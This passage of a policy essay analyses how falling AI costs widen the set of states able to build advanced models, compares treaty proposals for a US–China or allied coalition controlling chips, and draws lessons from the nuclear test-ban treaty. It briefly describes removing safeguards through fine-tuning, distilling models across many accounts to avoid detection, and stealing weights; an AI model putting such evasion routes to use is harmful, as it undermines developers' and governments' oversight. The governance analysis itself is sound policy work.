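To estimate roughly how the number of capable states will change, suppose that a state can spend 0.1 per cent of its yearly output on one AI project. This is a serious but not desperate commitment, about a twentieth of the 2 per cent that NATO members long aimed to spend on defence. A $1 billion project then requires an economy of $1 trillion.

About 20 economies are that large, according to the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. Poland and Switzerland are almost exactly at the threshold, so the count can change with exchange rates. The standard rate from the previous section assumes that the cost of the same capability falls by a factor of 4.23 each year. At that rate, an economy of $236 billion would be large enough after one year, $56 billion after two and $13 billion after three.

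The same rule gives a very different answer for frontier training runs. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimated cost of $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and assume that this cost keeps growing at its historical rate, 2.4 times a year, until 2028. The table compares the two, holding each economy at its 2025 size.

| Year | Cost of a fixed capability | Economies that could pay | Cost of the leading training run | Economies that could pay |
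|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | about 20 | $1.2 billion | about 20 |
| 2027 | $236 million | about 55 | $2.8 billion | 7 |
| 2028 | $56 million | about 90 | $6.6 billion | 2 |
| 2029 | $13 million | about 140 | not projected | not projected |

The number of states that could afford today's billion-dollar capability grows sevenfold in three years, while the number that could afford the frontier shrinks to two, the United States and China. The frontier column may overstate how many states could afford it. Abecassis and colleagues caution that the method behind their projections has significant limitations, and they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Only two or three economies could afford a run at even $5 billion.

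The counts in the other column grow even under the cautious assumption that better algorithms only halve the computation needed each year. In that case, they are about 40 in 2027, 65 in 2028 and 100 in 2029.

### Why the count is too high

A state that can afford to train a model may still be unable to build one. Eight states with economies of $1 trillion or more are not among the nineteen with models trained using more than 10^23 FLOP: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, Spain and Turkey. Any of them could easily have paid for such a training run. Six states with smaller economies are on the list, including Bulgaria, whose economy is about a thirtieth the size of India's.

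Some of these oddities are probably faults in the data. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the CNAS index, mentions national models that developers in India, Italy and Spain trained from scratch. Either these models used less than 10^23 FLOP or the list missed them. Bulgaria's national model, BgGPT, builds on a model from the French company Mistral, so Bulgaria may owe its place on the list partly to Mistral's computation. Still, income is clearly a poor guide to which states have built models.

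Chips are the most obvious obstacle. A few companies supply nearly all of them, so even a government with a billion dollars may be unable to buy any. Nvidia supplies the AI chips for 45 per cent of the national infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China managing without American technology in the near term.

A low-income state cannot escape this by building more cheaply. In a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled the cost of producing AI compute in 85 countries and found that it differs by only 12 to 20 per cent. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price, so cheap electricity or land saves little. The count above therefore uses output at market exchange rates. Adjusting for local prices would make India look much richer, but Nvidia does not charge Indian buyers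 less.

Electricity limits the largest projects more than small ones. The New Carlisle site draws about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of New Zealand's peak demand. At the same rate, the 1,536 chips behind A.X K1 would need only two or three megawatts, which almost any country could supply. As the computation needed for a given capability falls, its cost and electricity use fall too, so electricity becomes less of an obstacle.

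People and know-how are harder to buy. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A newcomer also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts, so if the successful training run costs a billion dollars, the whole programme costs several billion.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, more than any country can easily cover. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions it records, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. What a government can do on its own depends a good deal on which positions its companies hold and which activities take place on its territory, and a state's income shows neither.

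### Why the count is also too low

The figure of 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and a determined government can exceed it. According to CNAS, the UAE has budgeted $3.54 billion for a single government cloud in Abu Dhabi. That is about 0.6 per cent of the country's yearly output, though the spending may cover several years. If every state could spend that share, nearly 60 could pay for a billion-dollar project today instead of 20.

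Authoritarian governments can spend a larger share of output on AI because they do not have to persuade voters to fund it over hospitals. North Korea built nuclear weapons with an economy of a few tens of billions of dollars. If it spent 0.1 per cent of output on AI, it would be among the last states able to afford an advanced model, but it could build one much earlier if its leaders gave AI the same priority as nuclear weapons.

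Companies do not follow the rule either. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, which is more than 0.1 per cent of the yearly output of the United States. A company with that much money could build one in a small country whose government could not afford it, and treaty inspectors would then need that government's cooperation.

### What national programmes have produced

The governments that have tried so far have mostly aimed well below the frontier. By June 2026 the CNAS index covered 185 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. About a third were models, and 21 of these were sub-frontier models trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Ten countries account for roughly 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few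 hundred million dollars, which is too little to train a frontier model but more than enough to reach an older level of capability.

South Korea's A.X K1 shows how little such a model can cost. A group of companies and universities under SK Telecom trained it with government support, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. SK Telecom bought the chips, but renting H100s for the same number of hours at March 2026 prices would have cost about $4 million to $6 million, and H200s perhaps somewhat more. This leaves out salaries, data and experiments, but several dozen governments could still easily afford it. SK Telecom has published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

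A state can build a model with less work by starting from an existing one. The UAE did this with K2-Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 released in September 2025. They started from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Uganda, whose economy is about a ninth the size of the UAE's, also has a national model project that builds on Qwen. Consensus Drift found that 23 of the 40 national model projects that disclose their method used an existing model, at least in part.

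According to Consensus Drift, Japan, India, Germany and South Korea all have projects to build frontier AI from scratch. Under the projections above, none of them could stay at the frontier beyond 2027 by spending 0.1 per cent of national output.

### Could mid-sized economies build together?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone. Abecassis and colleagues agree, and propose that such countries, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models jointly. Their main argument is that the countries can share the fixed cost of training a model, although each must pay for its own use of it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site that summarises the proposal, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies.

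The European Union has enough money to build a leading computing cluster. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the Union's combined output of about $21 trillion.

Europe already has some of the chips it would need. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each matches an H100 and Jupiter does nothing else, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The European Union also plans to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Any one of them could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. But these plans depend on American companies continuing to sell the chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. And although Grok 4's run was the largest known in 2025, a run of that size will be well behind the frontier by the time the gigafactories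 open.

On talent, Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent those countries have now, because it includes anyone who was born there, even a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries and an inspiring project could bring many of these people home. They may be right, but American companies can also offer good salaries, and they have far more chips. The most-cited researchers also may not be the people who know how to run a very large training project, since companies now keep most of that knowledge secret.

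Europe already has developers with some experience, which is a better reason to take the idea seriously. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted 45 large-scale models from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom by 2025.

European governments have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Its starting budget is less than half the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027, and about a tenth of the cost of the leading cluster. With this budget, the lab could probably reproduce a frontier capability a year or two after it first appears, but it could not keep pace with the leaders unless governments put in many times more.

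Capable states are harder to count when countries pool their resources. If 27 countries share one laboratory, inspectors have one more project to check, but 27 more governments have a claim on the result, including some that could not have built a model alone for years. A treaty could deal with the laboratory through its host state, but only if the other members do not keep their own copies of the weights.

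### Routes that need no full training run

So far "building" has meant training a model from the beginning. A state that only wants to have a capable model has cheaper options.

The easiest way to get an advanced model is to download one. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so states that have never trained a model can run one well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A compressed version fits on a single server with eight H100s, which costs about $250,000 at 2025 prices. By the 0.1 per cent rule, nearly every state could afford that.

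A developer can then fine-tune the downloaded model, for example on texts in the national language, for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training run. Fine-tuning can also remove the original developer's safeguards, and it would fall below a limit on training compute if the rules counted only the extra computation.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions, which a developer can do without the other model's weights. It works less well for abilities that are hard to convey through answers alone, and the company that owns the original model can close accounts that look suspicious. But a patient customer can spread the questions over many accounts. A state that does this controls the resulting model, and no one else can switch it off.

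Finally, a state can steal a model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Success depends on the quality of the state's spies and of the developer's security, and national income has little to do with either. The state gets a frontier model without paying to train it, but it doesn't gain the expertise to build the next one, and it still needs chips to run the model at scale.

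A treaty against misuse must include the states where developers publish model weights, and those states must join before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Few such states are at the frontier, but many are just behind it. Consensus Drift found that 43 of 50 national model projects had released their weights in some form or planned to.

The worry about loss of control is mostly that somebody will build AI more advanced than any that exists. Downloading a model does not do this, but it lets a newcomer spend its whole budget on improving that model. A count based on the cost of training from scratch will therefore be several years late in including some states.

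Abecassis and colleagues doubt that followers can rely on open weights for long. They expect security agencies in the leading states to press companies not to release models as they become more dangerous. This may already have begun. Meta has said that its Muse Spark model is not suitable for release in its current form, partly because of safety reviews of its biological and chemical capabilities, and Alibaba has signalled that it too will become more closed. In the short run, fewer open models would mean fewer states with a capable model. But Consensus Drift points out that governments that can no longer rely on Llama or Qwen may decide to train their own models, and a treaty would then have to include more states.

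## Could a few states keep the rest from building it, and for how long?

About 140 states could pay for AI capability that costs a billion dollars today by 2029, according to the rough count in the previous section. A treaty that needed all of them from the start would probably never begin. But these states would also need chips, and companies in a handful of countries control the supply. Some researchers therefore propose a core coalition, a small group of states that would start a treaty and try to bring in or restrain the rest. Its members would accept limits themselves and withhold chips from states that did not.

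### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues at MIRI base their draft treaty on this plan. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would make its main decisions by consensus and could admit more members. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues want as many states as possible to join eventually, but only a few to control the rules, so that the rules can change quickly.

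The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the data centre. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be housed in a declared facility that is open to inspection.

A small, unwatched cluster of sixteen H100s, used efficiently, could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already existed when the treaty began. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public.

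Only treaty members could own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might contribute to superintelligence. Members could trade these chips with each other fairly freely, as long as the technical body tracked every transfer. Selling a machine that makes chips, even to another member, would need the agreement of the whole Council, because the buyer might later leave the treaty and keep the machine.

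A post by MIRI's governance team sets out what treaty members would do if a non-member moved towards superintelligence. They would begin with sanctions, go on to cyberattacks on the project, and in extreme cases seize or destroy its hardware. Members would have to be willing to attack a state that had broken no treaty rule that bound it.

The draft includes these measures because, by the earlier estimate, the next developer would catch up in only a couple of years if the United States and China halted alone. Scher and colleagues support that estimate with a comparison of models from different countries by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The estimate also agrees with the earlier calculation that a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 1.6 years behind. The two founders would therefore have roughly two years to bring in the other potential developers or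 cut them off.

One or both countries might not want to start. An August 2026 article in the security magazine War on the Rocks considers a milder arrangement, in which the two countries only declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. Both would plausibly want this if they expected development to continue, if neither thought a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if avoiding emergency efforts to catch up mattered more to them than secrecy. But if a large lead brings a decisive advantage, the leading country has no incentive to take part. A full halt would require that country to give up far more than secrecy, so it would presumably be even less willing to agree, unless it was frightened of what it was building.

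### Other sets of founders

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making membership depend on how a state regulates AI. An international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier training, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only certified states could import the most advanced chips. The agency could grow out of existing cooperation between the AI safety institutes of the United States and its allies. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, followed by random audits.

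Belfield wants governments to know about frontier training and to have checked it for safety, not to stop it. The compute threshold would rise over time so that it always covered only the few largest runs. This makes the agreement easier to sustain than MIRI's, because frontier runs keep getting more expensive and fewer states can afford them. But Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites. Algorithms have already improved that much when measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

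A third plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would have a coalition jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would ban frontier training outside the joint project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

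A non-member country that agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing" and receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the project's equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other non-member would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought does not include Taiwan among the founders, to make it easier for China to join later, and does not include China because the United States would probably refuse to let it join.

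Forethought's plan begins with middle powers. Democracies other than the United States would organise before approaching it, so that they could bargain as a group. They could threaten to withhold lithography machines, for example, or to sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. Middle powers would also lead the joint project of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues propose, described in the previous section, but that project would add another frontier developer without restraining the existing ones.

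These proposals disagree most about China. MIRI puts China at the centre of the coalition, Forethought would invite it later, and Belfield would admit it if its regulation passed his test. If China stays out, the coalition has to restrain a country that makes its own chips.

### Where the coalition gets its power

Only a few companies can do each step of making an AI chip. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the smallest circuits. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

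Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and finds that they account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has 6 to 59.

A coalition can hardly run a chip embargo if ASML and TSMC are free to sell to anyone, so it also needs the Netherlands and Taiwan as members. A list of capable developers would leave both out, because in the data described earlier neither has trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. A supplier's membership matters because of one or two companies on its territory, whatever its national income.

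Taiwan also poses a legal problem, since China claims it and most states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could make arrangements for AI like those it has for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it will follow the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

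### China's own chips in late 2026

China is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain and has had some success at home. Chinese designs now have more than half of the country's AI chip market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

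Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia, though. Epoch AI estimates that its output in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip production doubles, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

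Memory is China's immediate obstacle. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as of late November, no Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping some from a supplier it had not named. Lithography will take longer to solve. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130, and notes that China's EUV prototype has made no chips. A Chinese start-up showed an EUV light source in October, but that component alone is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

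The AI chip supply chain is about as narrow as MIRI describes. It will probably stay that way for several years, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

A coalition would still need China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Five per cent of the world total given earlier is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

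Export controls can stop China from matching American scale, which matters if the worry is military advantage, but they cannot stop it from reaching a level of capability for which it already has the chips. A treaty against loss of control or misuse therefore needs China as a member. If China joined, other states would also have no rival supplier to turn to.

### What an embargo leaves in place

An embargo stops new sales but does not remove the chips that outsiders already have. On the earlier estimate, countries other than the United States and China held about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Many of these countries are American allies and would probably join early. But if inspectors lost track of even 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, about 170,000 H100-equivalents, that would be enough for another run of that size.

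Smuggling also weakens export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American export controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI if used alone, partly because of smuggling. Controls would have a better chance of working under a treaty that included both countries, because China would help enforce them instead of trying to get around them. Smugglers could still supply a third country, though probably on a smaller scale.

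A coalition would also have trouble with models that outsiders can download. Lawfare reports that when the United States first applied export controls to an AI model, the model's developer could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew its models from everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business can run on its own hardware, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A coalition that included China could have stopped Z.ai's release, but it could not have taken back the copies of Qwen that people already had.

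A core coalition therefore handles misuse worse than any other danger. Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors* that access to frontier models costs a few hundred dollars, and asks whether coordination between the United States and China would be enough to deal with malicious private groups. It would not be enough for models that are already public, because a coalition can only prevent the training and release of more dangerous ones.

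### Why the cost of enforcement rises

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a framework for thinking about how long such controls last. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it falls, so more actors find it worth having. The coalition will tolerate access by only some of them, so as more actors want the capability, the coalition has to do more enforcement to keep the rest out. Eventually the burden may exceed what it can sustain.

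Controls can thus weaken without any change in policy. But in Sytsma's framework, they fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them.

The earlier count of states that could pay, which rises sevenfold in three years, gives a sense of the pace. If each additional state cost the coalition the same amount to watch, its enforcement costs would rise just as fast. (Ability to pay is not the same as wanting the capability, so this is only a rough illustration.)

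Measures that raise the price for outsiders, such as export controls, mainly affect actors for whom the capability is only just worth its cost. Sytsma concludes that these measures delay outsiders for a limited time and may not contain them permanently. The earlier formula for a follower's delay shows why. Making a project ten times as expensive has the same effect as cutting the outsider's budget to a tenth, which causes a delay of 19 months at the standard rate, or 10 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year. Doubling the delay to 38 months at the standard rate would require making the project a hundred times as expensive as it was originally. This assumes that outsiders can get chips at some price. If they could not get any, the delay would last until they made their own or needed no more than they already had.

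Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Inspecting chip factories looks like a good example, because there are few of them and their number does not depend on how many governments want chips. Inspecting data centres is a worse example, since each new state that wants to build advanced AI may have several.

How much a delay is worth depends on how long it lasts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses this for a developer deciding whether to restrict a model or release it openly, but the reasoning carries over to chips. Suppose that an adversary who is denied a capability acquires it anyway at an average rate of λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years, and that future harm is discounted at a rate of ρ per year. Denial then leaves a fraction

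F(λ) = λ / (λ + ρ)

of the harm that the adversary would have done with immediate access. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, an average wait of ten years removes a third of the harm, a wait of two years removes 9 per cent, and a wait of six months removes about 2 per cent.

Restriction can also do harm, because it slows down people who would use the model for defence. Under certain conditions, open release therefore does less harm than restriction if others are catching up fast enough. But if misuse would be severe or the harm irreversible, restriction can be the better choice however fast others catch up. Human extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm, so those who fear it can reasonably support a coalition that gains only a few years.

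Sytsma advises spending those years on downstream safeguards, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. This advice is sensible for misuse but helps much less with loss of control, where a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous by itself and there may be nothing scarce left to control.

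### The shrinking cluster

Falling costs also make violations harder to detect. A training run that needs 100,000 chips needs a huge building and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today. The table gives the number of years until smaller clusters could train it in the same time.

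| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | now | now |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | unclear | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 100 | close to quite difficult | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 16 | exempt from inspection under MIRI's draft | 8 years | 3.8 years |

The middle rows matter most for a coalition. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the coalition has about four years before a violator could use a site that intelligence agencies might miss. If it falls by a factor of 10, the coalition has two. Scher's later estimate for followers was higher than 3, so the right-hand column is worth taking seriously. But if the capability needs ten million chips today, every date in the left-hand column comes about four years later.

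The exemption for small clusters weakens in the same way. Sixteen H100s now need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. With threefold progress each year, they could match that run's result in eight months a year from now, and in 27 days three years from now. The draft lets its technical body lower the thresholds, but each reduction brings more clusters under inspection. Eventually the dangerous clusters would include ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

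Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A steady threefold decline each year would give the coalition plenty of warning, but another design as important as the transformer might not.

### Can the coalition slow this down?

MIRI's team argues that the outsiders' stock of chips will also shrink over time, because chips break down with use and become obsolete, and a country that cannot buy new ones cannot replace them. This is true, but the losses are too slow to offset algorithmic progress at current rates. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a country can lose two-thirds of its chips and still do as much as it could the year before. Obsolescence matters even less under a freeze, because an old chip is obsolete only in comparison with newer ones, and the outsider needs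 to reach a fixed level.

Chip ageing would matter much more if algorithms improved more slowly. If they became only 1.2 times as efficient each year, losing 17 per cent of a country's chips annually would be enough to cancel out the gain. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so few that governments could interview many of them and watch for secret projects. Members would forbid their citizens to help such research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to work on something safer.

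Outsiders could still do their own research. MIRI's team accepts that this research might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects that to take a country with little compute many years. This expectation has some support from Gundlach and colleagues, who traced much of past progress to methods that help mainly in large training runs. A government without many chips would struggle to discover such methods because it could not test them at that scale.

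This reply assumes that the outsider is short of both compute and people. A single wealthy country with 100,000 chips would not be short of compute, and MIRI's team admits that a few experienced researchers who moved there could make a large difference. The ban also cannot remove research that journals have already published. And if an existing model can do much of the research itself, outsiders need fewer experts. For this reason, Scher and colleagues say that the halt must begin before such a model exists. Otherwise governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

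Detection may improve too. Sales records, electricity use and informants can reveal sites that satellites miss, and chipmakers could build in security features that let inspectors check a chip's use remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. If the smallest dangerous cluster shrank threefold each year, it would be 9 to 243 times smaller by then. The features would work best on chips that members had tracked from the factory, and would do little about old chips in a country that refused to let inspectors in.

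The reply about research is the most important of the three, because a research ban could change how fast the number of chips in the table falls. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the fall from 100,000 chips to 1,000 would take about 11 years instead of four. Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve this. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research, but AI research needs no rare materials and many more people already know how to do it.

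Whether four years or eleven would be enough depends on what the coalition is for. Forethought wants a short monopoly during which the joint project can slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A core coalition that includes the chip suppliers could plausibly keep a monopoly long enough for that. MIRI wants a halt that might last decades, which on these figures a few states could not sustain alone. Its plan depends on bringing in nearly every other state within the first few years, and the longer the founders wait to begin, the less time they will have to do so.

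## How have earlier treaties decided which states must join or bear the full duties?

A coalition that wants nearly every other state to join its treaty must specify which states have to join before the treaty can take effect, and which must bear the full duties. Negotiators of earlier treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear weapons chose quite different rules, and enough time has passed to see how each one turned out.

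### The test ban treaty and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. These states belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in June 1996 and took part in its work that year. They also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The annex therefore lists states by capability, since a state with a reactor has some of the expertise, and perhaps the material, needed to build a bomb.

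The negotiators were mainly worried about eight of the 44. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks by a British disarmament group, identifies them as the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the treaty should not take effect until all eight had joined. But when Britain suggested wording that covered only those eight, India, China and Israel objected that it singled them out. Britain then proposed a list of 37 states that were to host important monitoring equipment, and India responded by withdrawing its monitoring stations. The reactor list avoided this problem because India could not withdraw from it as easily, but it also gave a veto to 36 other states, most of which had no interest in conducting nuclear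 tests.

The test-ban negotiators considered other rules for bringing the treaty into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention had needed 65 ratifications from any states, and India and Australia liked having a simple number. The United States suggested 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers. As a fallback, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed that if some listed states had still not ratified after five years, the treaty would take effect among the states that had, provided there were at least 75 of them. Any state that had ratified could first ask for a conference, which could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote.

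Russia and Britain rejected the fallback, and China joined them in opposing any kind of waiver. Under the final text, the states that have ratified can do no more than hold conferences on how to speed up ratification by the others. Several delegates dismissed this as a "handwringing conference", and 14 had been held by the end of 2025.

About 80 states had ratified the treaty by September 2001, according to the ratification dates in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Ramaker's fallback, had it been accepted, could therefore have brought the treaty into force in March 2002, though without the United States, China or India. Some governments might have ratified more slowly if ratifying had had immediate consequences, but the treaty would still have taken effect.

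By September 2025, 35 of the 44 listed states had ratified, according to the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in place, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. A year later, total ratifications worldwide had risen from 178 to 179, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the same nine listed states were still missing.

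Only two of the eight states that the list was meant to capture, Britain and France, have ratified, compared with 33 of the other 36.

### Why a long list of required states is so fragile

When a treaty requires every listed state to ratify, each added state lowers the odds that it enters into force, even a state listed only to avoid singling out others. If each of 44 states has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and decides independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10 per cent. At 98 per cent each, the chance is 41 per cent. With only eight required states at 95 per cent each, it is 66 per cent.

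In practice, states do not decide independently, and this can make matters worse. If a treaty needs everyone, each holdout can cite the others to justify staying out. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, and the chairman of its lower house complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. *Nuclear Testing* (2026), a collection of documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces his statement.

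A state can also resent the requirement itself. The clause was meant to secure India's membership, but India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the negotiators in June 1996 that India would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. Ramaker replied, correctly, that the clause placed no legal obligation on a state that stayed out. But by staying out, India would still have held up a treaty that most of the world wanted. The Acronym Institute concludes that the clause gave India a cause, or an excuse, to block the text in Geneva. The treaty's supporters had to take it to the United Nations General Assembly instead.

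Bangladesh, which was on the list because of a research reactor, objected over cost rather than sovereignty. It told the conference that as a very poor country it would have to base its decision on "budgetary arithmetic". It ratified in 2000, but for over three years before that it could have stopped a treaty about superpower weapons tests by deciding that membership cost too much.

### Life without entry into force

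The test ban has been of some use. Its organisation had 293 certified monitoring stations at the end of 2025 and a budget of about $139 million a year. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century. But India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, after the treaty had opened for signature. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Neither had done so by September 2026.

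In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but it can reliably identify explosions only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, and these were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that one of them could have been an explosion or a small earthquake. An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but as the head of the treaty's organisation has twice pointed out, inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force.

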